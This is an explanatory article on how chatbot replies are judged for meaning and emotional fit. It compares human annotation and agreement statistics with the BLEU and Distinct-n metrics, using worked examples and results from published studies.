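# Human evaluation of meaning and emotion in chatbot replies, compared with BLEU and Distinct-n

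## What is being scored, and how the scores are computed

Open-domain dialogue is conversation on any subject, with no fixed task to complete. A chatbot built for it receives a message (the post) and produces a reply. A booking assistant is fairly easy to evaluate, because one can check whether the user got the right ticket. Open-domain replies are harder to evaluate, because a single post has a huge number of acceptable replies, and two good ones may not share a word. Developers therefore ask people to judge the replies, or they use an automatic metric, which is a formula that turns text into a number. Lately they also ask large language models to judge them.

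When a chatbot responds to feelings, its replies have to make sense as answers, but their emotion also has to suit the speaker's state, and a reply can do one without the other.

### One post, several replies

Suppose someone writes, "I failed my driving test again this morning." The reply "Haha, failing a driving test is the best!" is on topic, but its cheerful tone is badly wrong. "Oh no, I'm so sorry about your cat" expresses a suitable emotion but is about the wrong subject. "That's rough, when can you retake it?" fits both the subject and the emotion.

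A reply is semantically appropriate if it is understandable and relevant to the post, and emotionally appropriate if its emotion suits the post. *Emotion-aware Chat Machine* (Wei, Liu and colleagues, 2019) scores each as 0 or 1. For meaning, an annotator gives 1 to a reply that clearly works as a response to the post, and 0 to one that is hard to understand or has little to do with the post. For emotion, the annotator gives 0 only when the reply's emotion evidently clashes with the post's, such as a happy reply to an angry post, and 1 otherwise. The group's follow-up paper, *Target Guided Emotion Aware Chat Machine* (2020), uses the same definitions.

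The meaning test is stricter than the emotion test. A reply must positively satisfy the meaning test to score 1, but it scores 1 for emotion unless something is plainly wrong. "I see" would pass the emotion test under almost any post. A high pass rate for emotion therefore means that few replies were plainly wrong, which is a weaker achievement than empathy.

Emotion consistency, despite its similar name, is a different test. It checks whether a reply expresses the emotion category the system was instructed to express. Only some systems need such an instruction. Wei and colleagues describe an earlier chatbot, the Emotional Chatting Machine (ECM), as one that generates a reply for an emotion category chosen in advance. If the instruction is "happy", the gleeful reply about the driving test passes, even though it is a terrible thing to say to someone who has just failed. A kind and fitting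 "I'm so sorry" fails if the instruction is "angry".

### BLEU: overlap with a reference reply

BLEU comes from machine translation. Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002), in *Corpus-based Comprehensive and Diagnostic MT Evaluation*, start from the idea that a machine translation is better the closer it is to a professional human one. In dialogue research, a reference reply written by a person replaces the human translation, and BLEU measures how many n-grams (runs of n consecutive words) the system's reply shares with the reference.

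The calculation begins with a precision for each n-gram length:

pₙ = (clipped number of matching n-grams) ÷ (total number of n-grams in the system's reply)

Clipping limits the credit for an n-gram to the number of times it occurs in the reference. Without it, a system could score well by repeating one word that is likely to appear in the reference. With several references, the limit is the largest count in any one of them.

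Precision alone would favour very short replies, since a reply consisting of one matching word has a perfect p₁. BLEU therefore includes a brevity penalty, BP. If c is the length of the system's reply and r the length of the reference, then:

BP = 1 if c > r, and BP = e^(1 − r/c) if c ≤ r

The final score multiplies this penalty by the geometric mean of the precisions up to length N:

BLEU-N = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(1/N)

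This version uses equal weights, and Papineni and colleagues use it with N = 4 as their baseline. The score lies between 0 and 1, though some papers multiply it by 100.

In this example, the reference reply to the driving-test post is "i am so sorry to hear that", which has seven words, and the system's reply is "i am so so sorry", which has five. The words "i", "am" and "sorry" each match once. "So" occurs twice in the reply but once in the reference, so clipping allows it one match, and p₁ = 4/5. Three of the reply's four bigrams (pairs of neighbouring words), "i am", "am so" and "so sorry", also occur in the reference, so p₂ = 3/4. The geometric mean of 0.80 and 0.75 is about 0.77. The reply is shorter than the reference, so BP = e^(1 − 7/5), or about 0.67, and BLEU-2 is about 0.52.

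Now change a single word of the reference and submit "i am so happy to hear that" as the reply.

| | "i am so so sorry" | "i am so happy to hear that" |
|---|---|---|
| p₁ | 4/5 | 6/7 |
| p₂ | 3/4 | 4/6 |
| Brevity penalty | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| BLEU-2 | 0.52 | 0.76 |

The callous reply wins comfortably. BLEU gives every word the same weight, and here the one word that differs carries all the emotion.

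Liu, Lowe and colleagues (2016), in *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System*, print the formula for pₙ with the n-grams of the reference in the denominator. That would make it a recall, the share of the reference that the system reproduced. Papineni and colleagues instead divide the clipped count by the total number of words in the candidate, meaning the system's output. Their reasoning depends on this choice, because they penalise only short outputs on the grounds that precision already drops when an output is too long. With the reference in the denominator, a system could copy the reference, add fifty words of rubbish and still get a perfect score. Short replies would be penalised twice, once by the brevity penalty and again by lower precisions. For "i am so so sorry", the precisions would fall to 4/7 and 3/6, and BLEU-2 would fall from 0.52 to 0.36. Liu and colleagues call the quantity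 a precision, so the printed denominator is probably a slip in notation, though the formula alone can't confirm what their code computed.

BLEU also works poorly on single short replies. "I am so so sorry" has no run of four words in common with the reference, so p₄ is 0. Because BLEU-4 uses a geometric mean, that one zero makes the whole score 0, even though the reply is decent. Modern implementations often apply smoothing, which replaces the zeros with small positive values. The original design largely avoids the problem by scoring a whole test set at once. It adds up the clipped matches over all outputs, divides by the total number of candidate n-grams, and computes one brevity penalty from the summed lengths.

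No smoothing method can credit a good reply for words that the reference doesn't contain. Papineni (2002), in *Machine Translation Evaluation*, states that a sentence with no words in common with the references gets 0, however fluent it is. This is tolerable in translation, because the source text limits what a correct output can contain, but a post limits its replies much less. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a speaker suggests seeing a movie, and the reference reply declines and proposes something active. A system reply that accepts and mentions a new film about Turing is reasonable, but its BLEU score is 0. It is therefore not very surprising that they found BLEU tracks human ratings of chatbot replies poorly.

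### Distinct-n: variety of wording

Distinct-n addresses another complaint about chatbots. Li, Galley and colleagues (2015), in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, were trying to cure neural systems of answering nearly everything with "I don't know" or something equally safe. To measure progress they counted how many different words and bigrams a system produced over a whole test set:

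Distinct-n = (number of different n-grams in all replies) ÷ (total number of words in all replies)

The division is there to stop long replies from gaining an advantage, though length still affects the result.

Suppose a system produces three replies: "i am so sorry", "i am so happy" and "that is so sad". Together they contain 12 words, 8 of them different (i, am, so, sorry, happy, that, is, sad), so Distinct-1 is 8/12, or 0.67. Of the nine bigrams, seven are different, because "i am" and "am so" each occur twice. Distinct-2 divides this count by the number of words, which gives 7/12, or 0.58.

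Some papers divide by the total number of n-grams instead. This doesn't change Distinct-1, but it gives a Distinct-2 of 7/9, or 0.78, for the same replies. With Li and colleagues' denominator, these three replies could not have scored above 9/12 even if every bigram had been different. Distinct-2 values from two papers are therefore comparable only if both papers use the same denominator.

The formula uses neither the post nor a reference reply. If the three replies answered, in order, posts about a failed driving test, a new job and the death of a dog, shuffling them so that "i am so happy" answered the news about the dog would leave both scores unchanged. Twelve different words drawn at random from a dictionary would get a perfect Distinct-1. The metric can show that a system keeps repeating itself, which was its original purpose, but not whether any single reply suits its post.

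### Human labels and how far people agree

People can read both the post and the reply, so they can judge what BLEU and Distinct-n miss. The simplest method is to label each reply pass or fail. A rating scale, say from 1 to 5, records degrees, but the numbers are harder to interpret. Papineni and colleagues ask whether a 4 on a five-point scale means the same as a 6 on a seven-point scale. The ratings become 0.75 and 0.83 when both scales are converted to run from 0 to 1, but nobody knows whether the raters meant different things. Averaging ratings also requires assuming that the step from 1 to 2 is as large as the step from 4 to 5.

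Because people judge differently, studies usually collect several judgements of each reply. With three annotators and a binary label, there is always a majority. Wei and colleagues let a third annotator settle conflicts, which gives the same result as a majority vote for a pass/fail label. On a five-point scale, three annotators can choose three different values, so researchers need another rule, such as taking the mean or the median.

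A majority vote hides whether the annotators were unanimous or split two to one. The raw percentage of agreement would reveal this, but some agreement arises by luck. Two people who toss coins to choose between pass and fail will agree half the time. Fleiss' kappa corrects for chance:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) ÷ (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the observed agreement and Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement at chance level, and negative values mean agreement below chance. Artstein and Poesio (2008) explain how to calculate both terms in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*. Pₒ is the share of annotator pairs who agree on an item, averaged over all items. Pₑ is calculated by pooling all the labels, finding the proportion in each category, and summing the squares of those proportions.

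Here are three annotators judging the emotion of four replies:

| Reply | Pass votes | Fail votes | Agreeing pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0 | 3 of 3 |
| B | 3 | 0 | 3 of 3 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 1 of 3 |
| D | 0 | 3 | 3 of 3 |

Pₒ is (1 + 1 + 1/3 + 1) ÷ 4, or 0.83. Of the 12 votes, 8 are passes and 4 are fails, so Pₑ = (8/12)² + (4/12)² = 0.56. Kappa is (0.83 − 0.56) ÷ (1 − 0.56), or about 0.63 using the unrounded inputs.

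Now suppose that all three annotators had passed reply D instead of failing it. They still agree on D, so Pₒ is still 0.83. But 11 of the 12 votes are now passes, which raises Pₑ to 0.85. Kappa therefore falls from a respectable value to −0.09, which is worse than chance, even though the annotators agree as often as before.

High kappa values are very hard to reach when nearly all items belong to one category, which is called the prevalence problem. Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, gives an example in which two raters agree on 94.4% of 125 cases, yet the two-rater form of the same coefficient is −0.03. Gwet argues that the usual estimate of chance agreement goes wrong at such extremes and proposes another coefficient, AC1, which is 0.94 for the same data. The problem matters for emotion labels that record only evident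 clashes, because most replies may pass. A low kappa could then come from confused annotators or from a shortage of failures, and the raw vote counts help to distinguish the two.

Fleiss' kappa also treats all disagreements alike, so ratings of 4 and 5 lower it as much as ratings of 1 and 5. For rating scales, Artstein and Poesio therefore prefer weighted coefficients such as Krippendorff's alpha. They also warn that agreement does not guarantee correctness, since annotators may share a prejudice.

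### From two labels to one score

Suppose that annotators have labelled 100 replies from one system on both criteria:

| | Emotion passes | Emotion fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Meaning passes** | 45 | 5 |
| **Meaning fails** | 35 | 15 |

A conjunctive score gives a reply 1 if it passes every criterion and 0 otherwise. Wei and colleagues write it as the logical "and" of the two labels. The share of replies that score 1 is the joint rate, here 45%. An averaged score lets strength on one criterion make up for weakness on the other, so a reply that passes one of the two tests, such as the sympathetic remark about the cat, gets 0.5 instead of 0. The system's average score is 0.65. The separate pass rates in this table, 50% for meaning and 80% for emotion, determine the average but not the joint rate, which could be anywhere from 30% to 50% depending on how many replies fail both tests. If a paper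 publishes only the separate rates, readers can't tell exactly how often the chatbot's replies pass both tests.

The conjunctive rule ignores how well a reply meets each criterion, and one mistaken label is enough to give a good reply a 0. The score can also depend on whether the majority vote is taken before or after each annotator's two labels are combined. Suppose one annotator passes a reply on both criteria, a second only on meaning, and a third only on emotion. If the majority vote comes first, the reply passes each criterion two to one and scores 1. If each annotator's labels are combined first, only one of the three passes the reply, and it scores 0.

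## BLEU against human ratings of Twitter and Ubuntu replies

### A translation metric for conversation

BLEU entered chatbot research in 2011, when Alan Ritter, Colin Cherry and Bill Dolan trained a statistical translation system on Twitter conversations, treating each post as the source text and its reply as the translation. Liu and colleagues recount that this system beat retrieval programs, which look up an existing reply instead of composing one, on both BLEU and human evaluations. That made BLEU look trustworthy, and several later groups kept it when they moved to neural networks. BLEU was also convenient. Galley, Brockett and colleagues point out in *ΔBLEU* (2015) that it isn't practical to run a new human evaluation every time researchers build a model or change its settings, and BLEU had a good record in translation.

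Using BLEU to score replies assumes that a good reply shares many words with the reference. The reply about the Turing film is sensible but scores 0. Giving credit for synonyms wouldn't help, because the reply accepts the invitation to the cinema and the reference declines it. Unlike correct translations of the same sentence, good replies to the same message can have opposite meanings.

### What the volunteers' ratings showed

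Liu and colleagues tested the assumption on two kinds of conversation. One dataset was casual chat from Twitter. The other was the Ubuntu Dialogue Corpus, a collection of chat logs in which people help each other with technical problems in Ubuntu, a version of the Linux operating system. From each dataset they took 20 conversations and gathered five possible replies to each:

- a message drawn at random from elsewhere in the test data
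- a message found by keyword matching
- a message selected by a neural retrieval model
- a new reply generated by a neural network called HRED
- a reply written by a human annotator

Twenty-five volunteers from a computer science department rated the replies from 1 (not appropriate or sensible) to 5 (very reasonable). The researchers dropped two volunteers because their agreement with the others was too low (kappa below 0.2). They didn't ask the volunteers about fluency, since people had written four of the five replies to each conversation. They also didn't ask about emotion separately, so each rating combines whatever the volunteer thought mattered.

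The comparison with BLEU uses Spearman's correlation, which measures how closely two sets of scores agree on the order of the same items. It is 1 when the orders are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

| Compared with human ratings | Twitter | Ubuntu |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU-1 | 0.17 | −0.03 |
| BLEU-2 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| BLEU-3 | 0.34 | 0.09 |
| BLEU-4 | 0.34 | 0.12 |
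| One half of the judges against the other half | 0.95 | 0.96 |

BLEU-2 correlated weakly with human ratings on Twitter, and no version of BLEU had a detectable correlation with them on Ubuntu. With only 100 replies per dataset, the 95% interval around Twitter's 0.36 runs from roughly 0.17 to 0.52, and the interval around Ubuntu's 0.12 runs from about −0.08 to 0.31. A larger study could find quite different correlations, but they would be very unlikely to come anywhere near 0.95.

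The 0.95 correlation somewhat overstates how closely individual people agree. Each half's scores are averaged over eleven or twelve volunteers, which largely cancels out individual quirks. Tsuta, Yoshinaga and Toyoda (2020), in *υBLEU*, compared single raters with each other on Japanese Twitter replies and found correlations between 0.63 and 0.77. That range is probably the better standard for a metric meant to replace one annotator, and BLEU is still far below it.

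Liu and colleagues suggest that BLEU matched human ratings so much worse on Ubuntu than on Twitter because the Ubuntu reference replies contain specific technical words that the systems rarely produced, and because acceptable replies may vary more. Technical chat is also hard for outsiders to judge. In *On the Evaluation of Dialogue Systems with Next Utterance Classification*, Lowe, Serban and colleagues (2016) asked people to pick the real next message out of five candidates. Crowdworkers with little or no knowledge of Ubuntu picked correctly 53% of the time on Ubuntu and 74% on Twitter, while eight students with Ubuntu experience reached 84% on Ubuntu. But confused raters don't explain the BLEU result, because the volunteers who rated replies for Liu and colleagues also came from a computer science department, and the two halves of the group agreed with each other as closely on Ubuntu as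 on Twitter.

### Zeros, length and stopwords

BLEU-4 looks almost as good as BLEU-2 on Twitter, which is strange, because most of its scores were practically zero. Only four replies had a BLEU-4 above one billionth. The explanation lies in smoothing, which keeps p₃ and p₄ just above 0 when a reply has no three-word or four-word match. If the substitute value is the same constant ε each time, then:

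BLEU-4 = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × ε × ε)^(1/4) = BP × √ε × (p₁ × p₂)^(1/4)

Since √ε is the same for every reply, replies can differ only in p₁, p₂ and the brevity penalty, which are also the components of BLEU-2. The two metrics therefore rank the replies in nearly the same order, and their Spearman correlations are nearly equal. Their Pearson correlations differ more because Pearson's depends on the sizes of the scores as well as their order. On Twitter it is 0.39 for BLEU-2 but only 0.14 for BLEU-4, where a few replies with a real four-word match score far higher than the rest. Liu and colleagues call BLEU-3 and BLEU-4 scaled, noisy versions of BLEU-2 and recommend BLEU-2, though they add that longer n-grams might perform better on a larger test set, which would contain more non-zero scores.

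Length is another source of error. Liu and colleagues split the Twitter replies into those within about six words of the reference's length and those further from it. Mean BLEU-2 was 0.074 in the first group and 0.042 in the second, a drop of more than 40%. The mean human rating fell only from 2.66 to 2.57, which is well within chance. The raters never saw the reference, and they didn't seem to mind whether a reply matched its length.

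When the researchers also removed punctuation and stopwords, the very common words such as "the" and "to" that carry little content, BLEU-2's Spearman correlation on Twitter fell from 0.36 to 0.20. It should have changed little if BLEU-2 were measuring what a reply is about, so a good part of an already weak relationship seems to have depended on function words and punctuation. This result alone isn't enough to show that, since stripping short messages also leaves fewer bigrams to match, but it fits the rest of the evidence.

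### "Never felt more sad"

In one of the paper's examples, a Twitter user writes that they have never felt more sad. A friend asks why, and the user asks whether the friend really wants to hear such a long story. In the reference reply, the friend says they have all day and don't mind listening. The system replies "i know, i'm just so happy for you", followed by a row of exclamation marks.

The volunteers rated this reply poorly, but the embedding metrics, which Liu and colleagues tested alongside BLEU, scored it highly. These metrics represent each word as a list of numbers based on the words that tend to appear near it, so words used in similar contexts get similar numbers. Liu and colleagues suspect that the frequent "i" raised the score, and that "happy" has numbers similar to those of "welcome", which occurs in the reference.

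They count BLEU-1 among the metrics whose scores disagreed with the human ratings here. Apart from a placeholder for the user's name, the only word the two replies share is "i", which occurs twice in each. This gives two matches among nine words, and the brevity penalty lowers BLEU-1 to about 0.11. The two length groups in the study averaged 0.17 and 0.10, so BLEU-1 scored the reply as ordinary rather than good.

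BLEU-2, BLEU-3 and BLEU-4 were all close to zero for this emotional blunder. In the companion example, someone has asked how many people a venue can hold and received an answer. People rated the system's reply, "makes sense. thanks!", highly. The reference also expresses thanks, but in different words, so BLEU-2 was again close to zero, practically the same score as for the blunder. Neither BLEU nor the embedding metrics use the post in their calculations, so the sadness in the first message could not affect the scores.

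### More references, and references with ratings

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they used one reference per conversation, although BLEU's designers intended it for several. They expect BLEU to do better on narrower tasks, such as turning a fixed piece of information into a sentence, because there are fewer ways to do that correctly, but they didn't test this.

*Investigating Evaluation of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems With Human Generated Multiple References* (Gupta, Mehri and colleagues, 2019) gives an example that shows why several references are useful. A caller reports a break-in to the emergency services. The reference reply asks when it happened, but the operator could just as well ask whether anything was stolen, or promise to send someone. With all of these as references, more good replies will match at least one.

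A year before the study by Liu and colleagues, Galley and colleagues had introduced ΔBLEU, a metric that uses references of mixed quality and weights each by a human rating. For each Twitter post, they retrieved 15 replies from similar exchanges and added the post itself, as if the system had repeated it. Five crowdworkers rated every candidate, and the researchers rescaled the ratings to run from −1 to +1. "The weather in russia is very cool", a reply unrelated to the message before it, got −0.7. Each matching n-gram receives the weight of the highest-rated reference that contains it, and this weight can be negative. The new pₙ is the sum of these weights divided by the highest total that the reply's n-grams could have received.

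In the driving-test example, suppose the references are "i am so sorry to hear that", rated +1, and "i am so happy to hear that", rated −1. Ordinary BLEU with both references would give the callous reply a perfect 1, since it copies the second. Under ΔBLEU, six of its seven words also occur in the good reference and add 1 each, while "happy" occurs only in the bad one and subtracts 1, so p₁ = 5/7. Four of its bigrams add 1 and two subtract 1, so p₂ = 2/6. The callous reply therefore scores 0.49, slightly below the sympathetic "i am so so sorry" at 0.52. This result depends on somebody having collected a reference with the wrong emotion and raters having marked it down. In the data that Galley and colleagues gathered, most references had positive ratings, and the negative ones improved the metric only slightly.

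Three later studies measured how much extra references help. Gupta and colleagues had crowdworkers write four more replies for each of 6,740 contexts in DailyDialog, a set of everyday English conversations, and compared BLEU with ratings of 500 replies. *υBLEU* retrieved its extra references from Japanese Twitter and used 300 rated replies. *Improving Dialog Evaluation with a Multi-reference Adversarial Dataset and Large Scale Pretraining* (2020) used an easier test, in which the metric only had to separate relevant replies from replies drawn at random from other conversations.

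| Correlation of BLEU-2 with human judgement | One reference | Several references | ΔBLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Galley and colleagues: differences between two systems over 100 replies | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.48 |
| Gupta and colleagues: ratings of single replies | 0.03 | 0.21 | – |
| Tsuta and colleagues: ratings of single replies, lowest and highest rater | 0.09–0.19 | 0.18–0.33 | 0.30–0.37 |
| *Improving Dialog Evaluation with a Multi-reference Adversarial Dataset and Large Scale Pretraining*: relevant or random | 0.22 | 0.40 | 0.29 |

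The rows measure different things, so only comparisons within a row mean much. Extra references helped every time, but they didn't bring BLEU close to the agreement of 0.63 to 0.77 that Tsuta and colleagues found between individual people. Adding even more may not help, since Gupta and colleagues saw the gains level off somewhere between four and eight references. Even on the easy test, BLEU-2 with four references classified only 69% of replies correctly, compared with 50% for guessing and 88% for a neural model trained for the task.

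The evidence for weighting references by human ratings, as ΔBLEU does, is mixed. The weights helped a lot in the original study and somewhat on Japanese Twitter, but four of the six people who rated the Japanese replies had also rated the references, which may have favoured ΔBLEU. On the relevant-or-random test, ΔBLEU did worse than plain BLEU-2. It also needs about 170,000 ratings for 2,114 test posts (sixteen candidate references per post, with five ratings each), and a new subject area needs a new set.

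A better defence of BLEU is that its designers never meant it for single sentences, and averaging over many replies does cancel out a lot of noise. *Automatic Evaluation of Chat-oriented Dialogue Systems using Large-scale Multi-references* (Sugiyama, Meguro and Higashinaka, 2017) scored replies by their similarity to many rated references, and the scores' correlation with human ratings rose from 0.51 for single sentences to 0.77 for whole systems. But averaging can't remove a bias that affects every reply in the same direction. On the full DailyDialog test set, Gupta and colleagues found that human replies had a mean BLEU-2 of 0.051 with one reference, below the 0.060 and 0.066 of two neural models. Models tend to produce common, predictable words, which match an arbitrary reference more often than an interesting human reply does. With five references, human replies scored higher, at 0.164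 compared with 0.106 for the best model. This is the strongest argument for collecting more references when using BLEU to compare chatbots.

Raters in these studies did not judge emotion separately. The reported correlations are between BLEU and ratings of overall appropriateness or relevance, so BLEU's correlation with emotional appropriateness could be higher or lower.

### BLEU in emotional dialogue research today

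Researchers who build emotionally supportive chatbots have kept using BLEU anyway. *Before and After ChatGPT* (Lee, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) reviews 146 studies published between 2020 and May 2024. Of the 27 papers it analyses closely, 18 report some version of BLEU, including six of the ten built on large language models. Most of the 18 add human ratings or side-by-side comparisons, but three of the six that use large language models list no human evaluation. Lee, Yoo and colleagues also note that BLEU correlates weakly with human assessments.

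*Emotional Support with LLM-based Empathetic Dialogue Generation* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes the second-place entry in NLPCC 2025 Task 8, a contest for systems that support people in distress. It still reports BLEU-4, alongside two other word-overlap metrics (METEOR and ROUGE-L), an embedding metric, Distinct-2 and Distinct-3, and a GPT-4 score for relevance, fluency, informativeness and logical coherence. The list omits emotional fit, which is odd for a contest about emotional support.

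Further training on the contest's dialogues raised the team's large model's BLEU-4 on the validation data from 0.93 to between 6.3 and 7.9, on a scale of 100. It is hard to tell how much of the gain came from better support and how much from learning the dataset's phrasing. GPT-4 scores might have helped separate the two, but to save money the team entered a placeholder of 100 for every model at this stage. GPT-4 did score their two test submissions, and the one with the lower BLEU-4 (6.25 against 7.43) got the higher GPT-4 score (87.2 against 85.2), though two submissions prove very little.

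*ES4R* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, January 2026) gives BLEU more support. It presents a system that responds to speech with empathy, and reports BLEU-1 to BLEU-4, ROUGE, Distinct and BERTScore, which compares words by their embeddings, as well as scores from GPT-5. The eight main systems rank in nearly the same order by BLEU-2 as by GPT-5's empathy score, with a Spearman correlation of about 0.90. These scores are averages over a test set, where BLEU should work best, and all eight systems had trained on the same dataset, so differences in writing style probably mattered less than usual. Agreement between two automatic scores also doesn't guarantee that either matches human opinion.

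At least one of the BLEU figures is a misprint. The paper lists a BLEU-3 of 0.0504 and a BLEU-4 of 0.2984 for LLaMA-Omni 2, but BLEU-4 could not be that much higher than BLEU-3 even if every four-word sequence in the replies matched a reference. The intended value was probably 0.02984.

Gao and colleagues had three researchers compare pairs of replies on 100 conversations, judging topic understanding, emotion recognition, specificity, practical advice and depth of empathy separately. Against OpenS2S, one of the stronger rivals, ES4R won 56% of the comparisons on emotion recognition, tied 35% and lost 9%. ES4R's BLEU-2 was 0.164, compared with 0.140 for OpenS2S.

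## Distinct-n and what it leaves out

Li and colleagues designed Distinct-n to track a single fault: neural chatbots kept giving the same few answers.

### A cure for "I don't know"

The chatbots used Seq2seq, an early neural design that encodes a post and generates a reply word by word. Li and colleagues trained one on film subtitles and tested it on lines from film scripts. Four stock sentences made up 32% of its replies. Two of them began with "I don't know", and the others were "Oh my god" and "I don't think that is a good idea". Even when the post was "what is your name?", the model gave "I don't know" a higher probability than "My name is Robert". Only 0.45% of the training sentences contained "I don't know", so the phrase was far more common in the model's replies than in its training data.

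The fault lies partly in how such a model picks a reply. It looks for the reply T with the highest probability given the post S, written p(T|S). There are thousands of possible names, which split the probability of an informative answer between them, while "I don't know" fits nearly every question. Li and colleagues switched to a criterion based on mutual information, a measure of how much the post and the reply reveal about each other:

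score = log p(T|S) − λ log p(T)

Here p(T) is the reply's probability regardless of the post, and λ sets the size of the penalty for common replies. Suppose "I don't know" has a probability of 0.02 after the question about the name and 0.01 in general, while "My name is John" has probabilities of 0.01 and 0.0001. An ordinary model picks "I don't know". With λ = 0.5, "I don't know" scores 0.02/√0.01 = 0.2 and "My name is John" scores 0.01/√0.0001 = 1, so the model picks "My name is John".

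Bayes' theorem turns the same criterion into (1 − λ) log p(T|S) + λ log p(S|T), where the second term measures how easily one could guess the post from the reply. The post is easier to guess from "Twenty-eight", which suggests a question about age, than from "I don't know", which could follow almost anything.

The researchers built a system from each formula. The penalty version tended to produce ungrammatical replies because the penalty applies to fluent sentences as well as dull ones. They therefore applied it only to the first few words. The reverse-model version collects a long list of candidates from an ordinary Seq2seq model and reorders them with another model that predicts posts from replies. *Why are Sequence-to-Sequence Models So Dull?* (Jiang and de Rijke, 2018) points out that this is much slower than ordinary Seq2seq because the search keeps 200 partial replies at every step.

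On the film data, Distinct-1 rose from 0.0056 for ordinary Seq2seq to 0.0184 for the penalty version and 0.0103 for the reverse-model version. BLEU, on a scale of 100, rose from 1.28 to 1.74 and 1.44, respectively. The paper reports the reverse-model version's BLEU gain as 28.2%, but 1.44 is only 12.5% above 1.28, so one of the printed numbers is wrong. A BLEU of 1.64 would fit the reported percentage.

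### More varied and less liked

The Twitter results include two older systems. One is the translation system that Ritter, Cherry and Dolan built, and the other adds neural scores to choose among that system's outputs. Li and colleagues also had people compare the reverse-model version with four other systems on 1,000 posts. Five judges saw each pair of replies and were told to prefer the one more specific to the conversation. The last column shows the average margin by which they preferred the reverse-model version, so 0 would mean no preference.

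| System | BLEU | Distinct-1 | Distinct-2 | Margin in favour of the reverse-model version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation system | 3.60 | 0.098 | 0.351 | 0.29 |
| Translation system with neural scores | 4.44 | 0.101 | 0.358 | 0.28 |
| Seq2seq | 4.31 | 0.023 | 0.107 | 0.11 |
| Seq2seq, likeliest word at each step | 4.51 | 0.032 | 0.148 | 0.08 |
| Penalty version | 4.86 | 0.033 | 0.175 | – |
| Reverse-model version | 5.22 | 0.051 | 0.270 | – |

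Among the neural systems, the judges preferred the more varied ones. But the translation systems had nearly twice the Distinct-1 of the reverse-model version and lost to it by the widest margins. The judges had instructions to reward specific replies, so a preference for safe ones can't explain this result.

Ordering the five systems by these margins gives a Spearman correlation of −0.5 with Distinct-1 and 0.9 with BLEU. The 0.9 probably overstates BLEU's agreement with the margins, because there are only five systems and the researchers had tuned their own method to raise BLEU. Still, the paper that introduced Distinct-n contained a clear case of replies that were varied but not good.

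Variety can also come from mistakes. Choosing the most likely word at each step raised Distinct-1 from 0.023 to 0.032, and Li and colleagues attribute this kind of gain to errors in the search for the most probable reply. Jiang and de Rijke similarly argue that feeding a random number into the generator makes replies more varied without making the underlying model better at producing varied answers.

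### Why longer replies score lower

Li and colleagues divided by the total number of words to avoid favouring long replies, but this favours short ones instead. Liu, Sabour and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric*, trace the problem to research on children's speech in the 1940s, when psychologists used the same ratio. The more a child said, the lower the ratio fell, because every word adds to the total but only a new word adds to the count of different ones.

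A simple model shows how large the effect can be. Imagine a generator that picks each token (a word or piece of a word) at random from a vocabulary of V, with equal chances for all. The probability that one pick misses a particular token is (V − 1)/V, and the probability that C picks all miss it is ((V − 1)/V)^C. The token therefore turns up at least once with probability 1 − ((V − 1)/V)^C. Adding this up over the whole vocabulary gives the expected number of different tokens:

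E = V × [1 − ((V − 1)/V)^C]

With V = 30,000:

| Tokens generated (C) | Expected different tokens (E) | Distinct-1 (E/C) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 984 | 0.98 |
| 10,000 | 8,504 | 0.85 |
| 100,000 | 28,930 | 0.29 |

The generator is the same in every row. If two such chatbots answered the same 1,000 posts, the one with ten tokens per reply would score 0.85 and the one with twenty would score 0.73. A larger test set also lowers the score, so Distinct-n scores from test sets of different sizes aren't comparable either. Real words are much less evenly distributed, and common ones such as "I" and "the" start repeating almost at once, which is why published scores for whole test sets are often below 0.05.

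### Expectation-Adjusted Distinct

Liu, Sabour and colleagues replace the total number of tokens with the expected number of different ones. If N is the number of different tokens in the replies, then:

EAD = N ÷ (V × [1 − ((V − 1)/V)^C])

The imaginary generator now scores about 1 in all three rows of the table. The researchers would have preferred an expectation based on real word frequencies, but they found no efficient way to calculate one. They assumed it would grow with length in roughly the same proportion as the result of the even-draw formula.

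They tested the new score on replies from ten dialogue methods, trained on DailyDialog and on OpenSubtitles, a collection of film dialogue. For each method they drew 100 random groups of 15 replies, and at least three crowdworkers rated the variety of each group compared with the other methods' groups. The researchers then correlated each method's average rating with its scores. Kendall's tau, the last measure below, depends on how many pairs of methods the two rankings put in the same order.

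| Correlation with human ratings | DailyDialog, Distinct-1 | DailyDialog, EAD | OpenSubtitles, Distinct-1 | OpenSubtitles, EAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Spearman | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| Kendall's tau | 0.27 | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.56 |

Every correlation is higher with EAD. Two methods tested on DailyDialog show why. One used a confidence penalty, which Jiang and de Rijke had recommended for reducing dull replies, and the other used unlikelihood training, which teaches a model to avoid certain words. Both had a Distinct-1 of 2.35%, but replies averaged 8.7 tokens with the confidence penalty and 9.9 with unlikelihood training. Unlikelihood training had the higher EAD, 5.23% compared with 4.80%, and crowdworkers also rated it higher, at 5.35 compared with 5.08.

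The improvement is fragile, though. With ten methods, the 95% interval around a Spearman correlation of 0.62 runs from about 0 to 0.90, which includes the old value of 0.42. On DailyDialog, AdaLabel was far ahead of the other methods in both scores and ratings. Without AdaLabel, the Pearson correlation on that dataset drops from 0.70 to 0.40 for EAD, and from 0.67 to 0.34 for Distinct-1.

The raters also had instructions to judge whether a sentence was diverse for its length rather than count its different words, on the grounds that new words are harder to add in a longer sentence. This is roughly the correction that EAD makes, so a fairer test would have left length out of the instructions. The experiment covered only single words, so it provides no evidence about an adjusted Distinct-2.

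Liu, Sabour and colleagues acknowledge that EAD makes an idealised assumption, that every word is equally likely to be drawn. They found EAD stable across text lengths on OpenSubtitles and Reddit, but on Twitter it still fell as texts grew longer, perhaps because the site's length limit makes people say more in fewer words. They advise checking how EAD changes with length in the training data before using it.

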